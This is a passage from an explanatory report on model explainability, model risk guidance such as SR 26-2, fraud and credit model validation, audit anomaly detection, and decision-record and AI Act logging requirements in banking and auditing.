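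The same ranking can miss a defect that is spread over many inputs. Suppose the training records come from a year when a factory closed and many of its workers, most of them from one ethnic community, defaulted. Ten of the model's inputs describe where people shop, and the model has learned to associate the community's shopping habits with default. Each of the ten adds 0.1 to a member's log-odds of default. Debt and missed payments have bars of 0.8 and 0.6, so the shopping inputs look negligible. Together they add 1.0, which raises a member's risk from 10% to 23%, and the lender refuses anyone above 20%. CFA Institute lists purchasing history and postcodes among the data that can stand in for ethnicity.

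A validator who already suspected the shopping data could add up the ten bars. A more reliable check is to compare the scores of people inside and outside the community who have similar debts and payment records. This reveals the gap even if nobody knows which inputs cause it, but it requires data on ethnicity, which lenders often lack.

Comparing the model with a simpler one shows what the bank gains from the added complexity. Uddin and Aziz tested several fraud models on 118,108 card transactions, of which 4,133 were fraudulent. The counts below are approximate and are calculated from the rates they report, with each model at the threshold that best balanced missed frauds against false alarms.

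| Model | Alerts | Frauds caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5,374 | 1,467 | 3,907 |
| Boosted trees | 2,681 | 1,633 | 1,048 |
| Graph network | 3,068 | 2,166 | 902 |

If an alert takes ten minutes to review, analysts would spend about 450 more hours on alerts from logistic regression than on those from boosted trees, and would still catch fewer frauds. This is a good argument against using logistic regression here, but a weaker one against readable models in general, because the comparison did not include a readable model that can represent curved relationships and interactions between pairs of inputs, such as the explainable boosting machine.

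Errors in preparing the data can spoil both the comparison and the explanations. Because fraud is rare, developers often add artificial fraud cases made by blending real ones. If they do this before separating out the test data, artificial cases end up in both the test data and SHAP's reference population. Uddin and Aziz cite a review by Zafar and Wu for this warning and added artificial cases only to the training data.

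The faults a validator finds are often simple to fix. The developers can delete the collections field, train on records from more years, or force the income curve to run in a sensible direction. The bank can also limit the model to the kinds of applicants it works for. But the developers may have spent a year on the model, and the sales department may be waiting for it, so the validator needs enough authority to insist on the fix.

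### The US guidance of April 2026

From 2011 until April 2026, the main US guidance on this work was a letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation then replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new text keeps the principle of "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who have the expertise to judge a model, the independence to be objective about it and the standing in the bank to get it changed. These are close to the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for overseeing individual decisions.

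The guidance mentions explanations only briefly, in the part on conceptual soundness, which concerns a model's design, assumptions and data. Evaluating the underlying theory may help for some models, and for others the guidance suggests that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A bank could therefore choose benchmarking and never compute an attribution. The guidance also doesn't mention testing whether an interpretability measure accurately reflects how the model works.

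Another part of validation, outcomes analysis, compares predictions with what happened. It would catch the collections leak, because the bank would see far more defaults than the 1.1% the model predicted, but only after the bank had made the loans.

The guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards", and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It replaces a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. Its definition of a model leaves out fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, so it would cover a learned risk score for a customer but probably not a rule that flags the same customer for making three cash deposits just under $10,000 in one week.

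US guidance now contains less about explainability than before. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied the new text, withdrew the agency's handbook for examiners on the subject. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the 2021 edition had called for deciding whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. Uddin and Aziz, writing about the older guidance, considered a fraud model that could not explain its flags "not deployable" however accurate it was. The general guidance no longer contains such a requirement, although lenders must still give true reasons for refusing credit.

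SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. According to the OCC's notice, the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including these kinds, "in the near future". More than seven months later, in early December 2026, there was no sign that they had published it.

PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report from June that examiners were raising AI in routine bank examinations. In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after a recent executive order's term for AI. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, and its scope includes credit decisions and fraud detection. The OCC (2026) suggests rating a system by the consequences of failure, how much it does on its own and how closely people oversee it. By these criteria, a simple rule-based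 agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

Explainability is one of many factors in that rating, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework also distinguishes approval by a person before the system acts from monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to step in. It creates no new obligations for banks. If a bank let a language-model agent close fraud alerts, an OCC examiner could ask how anyone would notice an alert closed by mistake, but the framework would not require the bank to have an explanation for each closure.

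### Supervisors outside the United States

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues published their paper for the Bank for International Settlements in September 2025, before SR 26-2. They found that few national authorities had specific guidance on model risk and that most of this guidance did not mention explainability, although many of its requirements are hard to meet if a model can't be explained. For instance, a board can't challenge a model that nobody can describe to it. The authorities that do address explainability differ in how much they require.

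| Authority | Position on models that are hard to explain |
|---|---|
| Canada's OSFI (2023 draft) | Validation should ensure that the relevant people can understand the model |
| UK Prudential Regulation Authority (2023) | Poor explainability makes a model count as more complex |
| Central Bank of the UAE (2022) | A bought-in model that the bank does not fully understand is not fit for purpose |
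| Japan's Financial Services Agency (2021) | Validation of a bought-in model may rest on the best available information |
| Switzerland's FINMA (2024) | Closer checks where a bank must justify decisions to clients, investors, staff, auditors or FINMA itself |
| International Association of Insurance Supervisors (2025) | Insurers could use simple models, or use complex ones only to challenge and refine traditional ones |

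In its principles for AI in finance, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) calls for channels through which customers can ask about an AI-driven decision, appeal against it and have it reviewed. In a 2024 paper on banks' practices, MAS observed few established methods for explaining the output of generative AI or judging its fairness. Customers can therefore appeal even when the bank has no good explanation of the output, but the reviewer then has to reassess the case from its documents.

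The UAE's rule is the strictest in the table and would be hard to apply widely. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the responding firms had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because they had bought it from others. SR 26-2 acknowledges that vendors often keep code and data secret, but still calls for banks to learn about a vendor model's design and monitor its results.

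Under risk-based rules, a model that nobody can explain gets a high risk rating, which brings stricter requirements, including those that depend on explaining the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call this somewhat ironic.

### A fraud alert from score to decision

Suppose a customer's card is used to buy £1,900 of electronics 400 kilometres from her last purchase. The bank's model scores the payment at 0.71, above the alert threshold of 0.60, so the system holds the payment and adds an alert to an analyst's queue. The analyst's screen shows the payment, the score and perhaps a bar chart.

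The bars cover only the model's inputs, such as the five measures of spending behaviour that Uddin and Aziz built: the time since the last transaction, the amount compared with the average of the past seven days, the number of transactions in the past 24 hours, the number of different merchants in the past week and the distance from the last transaction. The analyst could see from long bars for amount and distance that the payment is unusual for this customer, but not whether she is on holiday. He could look for a train ticket among her earlier payments, check whether other customers have reported fraud at the same shop, or call her.

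*Aiding Humans in Financial Fraud Decision Making* (2024) describes investigators who have to piece together alerts, transaction histories, social media information and the relevant law by hand. Most visual tools support only one part of this work, such as explaining the alert or drawing the pattern of transactions, so they add to what the investigator has to read. The paper proposes a single system that would also help investigators collect and combine evidence and revise the criteria they use to judge it. This emphasis seems right, because a clearer chart would not help the analyst with the £1,900 payment find the train ticket.

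A fraud reviewer may have to decide while the customer is standing at the till, and CFA Institute lists instant, understandable explanations during fast transactions as an unsolved problem. Money-laundering reviews usually allow more time, but the suspicious pattern may consist of forty transfers between six accounts over several months, and a bar chart for one transfer would show little of it.

The analyst then clears the alert, blocks the payment or passes the case to an investigator. A record of this choice is of limited use without the reason for it. "Cleared, customer confirmed by phone" is very different evidence from "cleared, looked normal", and no one can check later how reliable the clearances were unless the record distinguishes the two.

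The difference matters most if the bank trains its next model on these records. If analysts wrongly cleared one in ten of the 1,633 frauds that the boosted trees caught, about 163 frauds would enter the training data as legitimate payments. Cardholders would report many of them, so the bank could correct those labels. Money laundering has no cardholder to report it, so the label is often just an analyst's opinion. If charts make analysts agree with the model more often, as written rationales did in the experiment on screening innovations, their agreement will look like evidence that the model was right.

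The other 2,500 frauds in the test never produced an alert, so no analyst would have seen them. A bank can estimate how many frauds it misses by sending analysts a random sample of payments that the model did not flag. At this dataset's fraud rate of 3.5%, a sample of 1,000 would contain up to 35 cases, but the sample would have to be far larger where fraud is much rarer.

### Experiments with fraud analysts

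Research on explainable fraud detection rarely measures whether explanations help analysts. According to Uddin and Aziz, Zafar and Wu's review found that more than 80% of papers judged the quality of a model's explanations by the accuracy of its predictions.

Few experiments seem to have involved professional analysts. In *How Can I Choose an Explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) had fraud analysts review real transactions, first with the transaction data alone, then also with the score of a model already in use, and finally with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or a tool for tree models added to the score. The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone. When they had the model's score, they were more accurate with an explanation than without one.

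A study that compared only the second and third conditions would have concluded that the explanations helped. A bank might still accept the loss of accuracy, because faster analysts can review more alerts. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) then repeated the experiment under conditions closer to real work and found no evidence that the explanations added anything. Two related experiments can't show whether explanations would help at every bank, but they give a bank that buys an explanation tool for its fraud team good reason to run its own trial, with a group that sees no charts.

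### Safeguards or readable models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let banks use some models that fall short of explainability standards, because a ban could deprive banks of better tools for managing risk and customers of better service. Under their proposal, the model must perform clearly and significantly better than simpler ones and fall only a little short of the standard, and the bank must add safeguards suited to the risk. These include repeated stability tests, output monitoring, better data control, human oversight and automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme situations.

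Errors matter more in models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, because they could leave the bank with too little to absorb its losses. One suggestion is to allow complex models only for certain kinds of exposure, or to apply a stricter output floor. A floor limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement, which limits the damage from a faulty model even if nobody finds the fault. Under the Basel III rules, the floor is 72.5% of what the standard method gives, so if that method requires £100 million and the bank's models suggest £50 million, the bank must hold £72.5 million.

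Critics doubt that explanation tools can do the job that supervisors give them. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that post-hoc explanations can misrepresent the model and that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models instead. Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that such explanations fail when the two sides have opposing interests, because they are ambiguous and open to manipulation. This problem applies to a bank and its supervisor, since the bank can choose among correct charts and present the one it likes best, as the experiments with comparison groups showed. Complex models also may not always predict better than interpretable ones, according to a report by OSFI and the Global Risk Institute cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues.

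The safeguards protect the bank better than individual customers. A circuit breaker would stop a model that suddenly refused everyone, and an output floor keeps capital in the bank, but neither helps an applicant whose shopping habits push her from 10% to 23%. Human oversight is also a doubtful substitute for explainability, because the officer may need the explanation to know what to check.

Readable models would not solve every problem either. In the shopping example, the validator would have ten small curves to check instead of ten small bars, and might overlook them just as easily. But the curves would at least be the model itself, so the bank could not present a more flattering version.

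The case for requiring readable models is therefore stronger in lending than in fraud detection. Readable models have performed almost as well as opaque ones on many datasets like a lender's, a refusal can prevent someone from buying a house, and the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A mistaken card alert is often easier to correct, since a phone call can confirm the payment and the analyst can release it, and the graph network caught almost 50% more frauds than logistic regression. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention a modest first step that would suit both uses, which is to make developers justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler challengers across a range of scenarios. If a lender's opaque model were only slightly better, the lender's supervisor would have little reason to exempt it from a rule requiring readable models.

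## How auditors use explanations and decision records

Some auditors use a learned model to search a company's accounts for entries worth checking. Others examine a model, such as the lender's, to find out whether it and the people around it did what they should have.

### From a ledger entry to a red flag

A company's ledger consists of journal entries, which record amounts moving between accounts. International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 240 requires auditors to test whether these entries are appropriate, but a year's ledger can contain hundreds of thousands of them, and a team can examine only a few closely. Hardly anyone has labelled the false ones, so auditors can't train a model on known cases as a lender does. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev, 2026) describes using an anomaly detector instead. The detector learns what ordinary entries look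 like, scores every entry by how far it departs from them, and gives the auditor a ranked list.

One such detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes each entry into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the entry from them. It learns to rebuild common patterns well, so a large error suggests an unusual entry. Suppose somebody posts £48,000 to office supplies late on a Sunday night. With the fields scaled to make them comparable, the calculation might look like this:

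| Field | Value in the entry | Rebuilt value | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 4.0 | 1.0 | 9.00 |
| Time of posting | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.25 |
| Account: office supplies | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| Payment period | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The entry scores 11.35, the sum of the last column. If most entries score below 1, it will be near the top of the list. The amount makes up 79% of the score, so a chart would show it first.

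The auditor may still wonder what is odd about £48,000 in a ledger full of larger payments. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) describes a method that identifies the fields that contributed to the error or offset it. Suppose the average rebuilt amount is 0. For this entry, the real amount raises it by 2.5, the time raises it by 0.3 and the account lowers it by 1.8, giving the 1.0 in the table. The account moved the rebuilt amount away from the true value of 4.0, so the auditor learns that the amount is large for office supplies. Gnoss, Schultz and Tropmann-Frick, who discuss explaining unusual journal entries in *XAI in the Audit Domain*, consider existing explanation methods unsuitable for autoencoders.

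The auditor now needs the invoice, proof of delivery, the bank statement and the name of whoever approved the payment. The company may have placed a genuine bulk order. It may have bought laptops and booked them to the wrong account, which would be an honest misstatement. Or a manager may have paid a relative for nothing. The ledger entry, and therefore the attribution bars, could be identical in all three cases. The tool computes attributions from the ledger alone, and they measure how unusual an entry is, not whether it is true, so they are not evidence of misstatement. *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) found a similar problem in cryptocurrency transactions, where different types of fraud often had overlapping SHAP values.

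False entries can also look ordinary. If a bookkeeper has posted a fake £2,000 cleaning invoice every month for three years, the detector has learned to treat the invoice as normal.

In *AI in audit* (2025), the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, describes an imaginary firm whose tool flags some journals because their values are uncommon for entries with that description posted at that time. The team checks the values and finds them correct. It then suspects the other journals with the same description, which the tool had treated as normal. Their descriptions turn out to have been recorded wrongly, although the transactions are genuine. The explanation helped by showing the team what the tool had compared the flagged journals with. Without it, the team would probably have cleared the flagged journals and looked no further.

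### A list full of hits

Explaining each flagged entry does not show which risks are missing from the list. Gronewald and colleagues planted five types of anomaly in four real ledgers, including extreme amounts, accounts never used before and unusual pairs of accounts. In the largest ledger, with about 280,000 postings, three detectors each placed an average of 98 anomalies among their first 100 postings. At least 95.8 of these were postings to a never-used account, so an auditor could read 98 correct explanations and learn almost nothing about the other four types.

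The detectors caught new accounts partly because of how the researchers had coded the data. Each account had its own column, and an entry in an otherwise empty column fit no pattern the detectors had learned. When the coding recorded only how common an account was, the detectors mostly missed new accounts.

Gronewald and colleagues propose a measure that divides the auditor's reviews equally among the anomaly types and gives no credit for hits beyond a type's share. With 100 reviews and five types, each share is 20, so a list with 98 hits of one type scores about a fifth of the maximum. A detector that compares each posting with its nearest neighbours found a third as many anomalies but scored higher (at least 0.284 against at most 0.226) because it found several types. Equal shares are a convention, and an audit team could give more weight to the risks it considers most serious.

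Feeding the auditor's decisions back into the model did little to widen the range of anomalies it found. On an artificial ledger with eight types of anomaly, learning from reviews raised the number of anomalies found per 100 reviews from 40.0 to 68.3, but the average number of types found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0. The auditor can label only what the detector selects for review, so the detector gets better at finding the types it already selects.

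### How auditors respond to red flags

Auditors often give too little weight to a tool's output, whereas people in many of the experiments on AI advice followed the AI too readily. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) reports an experiment in which 173 audit practitioners considered a case where a data test had found a possible sign of fraud. Among those told that they had developed the test themselves, 54% said that more work was needed and took the matter to their boss or the company's management. Only 26% did so among those told that they had inherited the test from someone else, and 34% did when they also received a memo on how it had been developed.

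The researchers attribute the drop to a weaker sense of ownership. They regard the memo as an inexpensive improvement, but if the three groups were of similar size, it changed the response of only about five people. The memo also explained how the test was built rather than why one figure stood out.

False alarms also make auditors less responsive. *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions* (Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues, 2020) found in an experiment that practising auditors showed little scepticism in response to red flags when the tool raised many false alarms. Consistently rewarding scepticism increased it only when false alarms were infrequent. An attribution might make each alarm quicker to check, but it does not reduce the number of alarms.

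Auditors also distrust advice because it comes from a machine. In *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022), auditors who received evidence against a company's own estimate discounted that evidence more when it came from an AI system than when it came from a human specialist. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) found signs of this aversion when the explanation was less specific. According to Gies Business (2026), auditors who feel that their AI skills are inadequate defensively discount good AI-based advice.

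An explanation that makes people agree with a model more often could therefore help in an audit, where the usual mistake is to ignore a warning. But these experiments did not test whether attribution charts help auditors find misstatements. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026) comes closer, with a tool for internal auditors that shows SHAP charts. Experts said the charts improved their confidence and documentation, but greater confidence is a doubtful benefit if it leads auditors to skip checking the invoice.

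### What regulators and standard setters expect

The international auditing standards let auditors choose their technology. ISA 330 requires procedures that respond to each assessed risk, so a list with only one type of anomaly would leave other risks untested. Gronewald and colleagues note that guidance from the board that writes the standards lets auditors follow up a selection of the items their tools flag rather than all of them.

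The FRC has published more detailed, non-binding guidance. In its 2025 document, it expects firms to record how they made a tool "appropriately explainable", and it accepts approximate, post-hoc explanations of how inputs affect outputs. In the FRC's example, the firm requires its teams to consider why the tool flagged an entry before deciding what evidence to get. This is a sensible use for an attribution, because even an imperfect one can help an auditor choose which document to open first.

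In March 2026 the FRC added guidance on generative and agentic AI. Its announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), describes this as the first such guidance from any audit regulator. The *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) warns that a tool may cover every transaction but provide less conclusive evidence about each one than a traditional check would. In one example, a language model summarises a company's board minutes and cites the passages it used, but the auditor still has to read the minutes. The guidance also suggests showing a model's chain of thought to prevent misunderstandings. This is a weaker safeguard, because written reasoning can omit what influenced the answer.

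The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) amended its standards in 2024 to cover software-assisted analysis, for audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Auditors who use such analysis to select items for investigation have to determine whether those items indicate misstatements or weak controls, so they still have work to do after reading a flag and its explanation. Accounting Today's *The AI revolution in accounting is real. So is the new risk* reports that the PCAOB's acting chair warned in December 2025 that overreliance on AI threatens auditors' professional scepticism.

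### Logs, queries and weights

An auditor may get only a model's logs, may also be able to run the model on chosen inputs, or may receive its weights and training data. The table shows what each kind of access can contribute to an audit of the lender.

| Question | Logs | Queries to the model | Weights and training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the lender follow its rule? | Yes, if the logs are complete | No, they show only what the model does now | No |
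| Would the model have treated another applicant alike? | Only if a similar applicant is in the logs | Yes | Yes, by running the model |
| What did the model rely on? | Only what the lender's own tool recorded | The effect of each change the auditor tries | Also which inputs it cannot have used |
| Why did it learn this? | No | No | Sometimes |

An auditor who has only the logs can check that every automatic refusal had a score above 0.20 and came from a model version the lender had approved. But the logged explanation is the lender's own account, and the lender may have chosen a flattering comparison group.

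An auditor who can query the model can resubmit an applicant's file without a missed payment that belongs to someone else, or with only her age changed. The auditor should first check that the lender has provided the model that made the decisions. If 500 logged files produce exactly the logged scores when resubmitted, it is probably the right one. Queries can still miss a rare rule, such as an extra penalty for people with a certain occupation who apply at a certain branch, because the auditor can't try every possible file. A file with just 40 yes-or-no fields has about 1.1 trillion possible versions.

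An auditor who has the model's weights can sometimes prove that the model did not use an input. If none of the 300 trees in a boosted model tests whether a credit card is at its limit, that field cannot have affected any score directly. Such a simple proof is rarely possible for large neural networks. The training data may show why the model scores some people badly, for example because it contains only 40 seasonal workers. Neither the weights nor the training data show what the loan officer saw on his screen, so even an auditor with full access to the model needs the logs.

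A bank that bought its model from a vendor may be unable to provide full access to it. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, internal auditors should generally judge whether the bank checks its models rigorously rather than repeat the validation.

In *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, Damen, Wiersma and colleagues suggest that internal auditors add their own explanation tool if a system has none. They demonstrate this with a model trained on German loan data. For one loan application, the tool LIME gave a low checking account balance and young age as the main reasons for a predicted default, which would give an auditor good cause to ask about age discrimination. The paper's results table also shows that 38 of the 59 test loans the model marked as bad were good. Explaining a single refusal would not reveal this, and Damen and colleagues want explanations to include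 information on the model's performance.

### What a decision record should contain

An auditor who wants to reconstruct the refusal at 0.23 a year later needs a record like this:

| Item | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input as the model saw it | Two missed payments, from the bureau file fetched at 10:02 | The bureau has since corrected the file, so a new run gives an approval |
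| Model version | Version 4 | The auditor tests version 5 |
| Threshold | 0.20 | Nobody can tell whether 0.23 meant refusal that day |
| Output | 0.23, refuse | The auditor cannot confirm that a new run matches the original |
| Explanation and its settings | SHAP, comparison group, sample size, random seed | A new chart gives a different main reason |
| What the reviewer was shown | Score and top three bars, but no bureau file | The auditor assumes that he saw the stranger's name |
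| Reviewer's action and time | Opened 10:14:05, confirmed 10:14:11 | A refusal that nobody read looks like one that somebody considered |

The FRC suggests that auditors keep similar details about their own tools, including the version, the configuration, the data or prompts they entered and how they used the output. If a team runs a tool several times, the FRC lets the team decide whether to document every run or only the last. This is a weakness, because a team could rerun the tool until it flagged few suspicious entries and keep no record of the earlier results.

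In *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) also propose recording the accountant's judgment before they see the AI's answer. Their protocol has four steps: an independent estimate, an AI output with links to its sources, a check of the evidence and reasoning, and a written conclusion. A record of the first step would show whether the accountant ever disagreed with the AI. The researchers acknowledge that someone whose first estimate is wrong may cling to it, and they have not yet tested the protocol on accountants.

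Links to sources need checking too. Huang and colleagues searched 1,406 pages of three banks' annual reports to find where 18 figures came from. The right page was among the first three results for every figure. Finding the page does not confirm that the figure has the right year, unit or meaning, so the record should show whether somebody checked the figure itself.

### The AI Act's logging duties

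Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the organisation that uses the system. Banks keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires. For credit scoring, the duties start in December 2027, along with the oversight rules.

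Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data. Their logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A lender could therefore argue that its credit-scoring logs comply even if they omit the explanation's settings and what the officer saw on screen. Six months is also a short time to keep logs for a loan, since a borrower may default, or a refused applicant may discover the stranger's debt, long after that.

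### Checking that the review was real

Damen and colleagues treat logs of decisions and human interventions as evidence that controls worked over a period. Such logs let an auditor reconstruct what happened and establish who was responsible, but even a complete record can describe a review that was only a formality. The officer in the table confirmed the refusal after six seconds, which is hardly enough time to read three bars. If he had left the file open for eight minutes, the log still would not show whether he had studied it.

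Override rates provide a rough check. Suppose 3% of refusals contain an error that an officer could find, and an attentive officer finds half of them. He would then override 1.5% of refusals, or about six in 400. If his decisions are independent of each other, the chance that he overrides none of the 400 is

(1 − 0.03 × 0.5)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2%

An officer who never overrides the model is therefore either much less attentive than assumed or working with a model that makes far fewer such errors. To find out which, the bank can give a random sample of his refusals to a second reviewer who has plenty of time and access to the credit bureau files. The bank should never make the override rate a target, because an officer who has to produce six overrides a month can meet the target by choosing any six applicants, whether or not the model was wrong about them.

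Test files with planted errors, like the fictional weapons inserted into airport X-rays, measure attention more directly. The bank should mix in files with correct refusals, since someone who overrides everything would catch every planted error. A single officer who catches 11 of 20 errors could plausibly have a true rate from about 32% to 77%. For a team that catches 110 of 200, the margin is about seven percentage points either way, provided the files are typical of its work.

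The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or officers will learn to recognise them. They should include cases where the reason shown on the chart looks sensible and only the bureau's record shows that the payment belongs to someone else. An officer who catches the obvious errors but misses these is probably reading the explanation instead of checking the file. Planted cases work less well for errors of judgement, such as giving too much weight to a nurse's short time in her job, because the bank often does not know the right decision.
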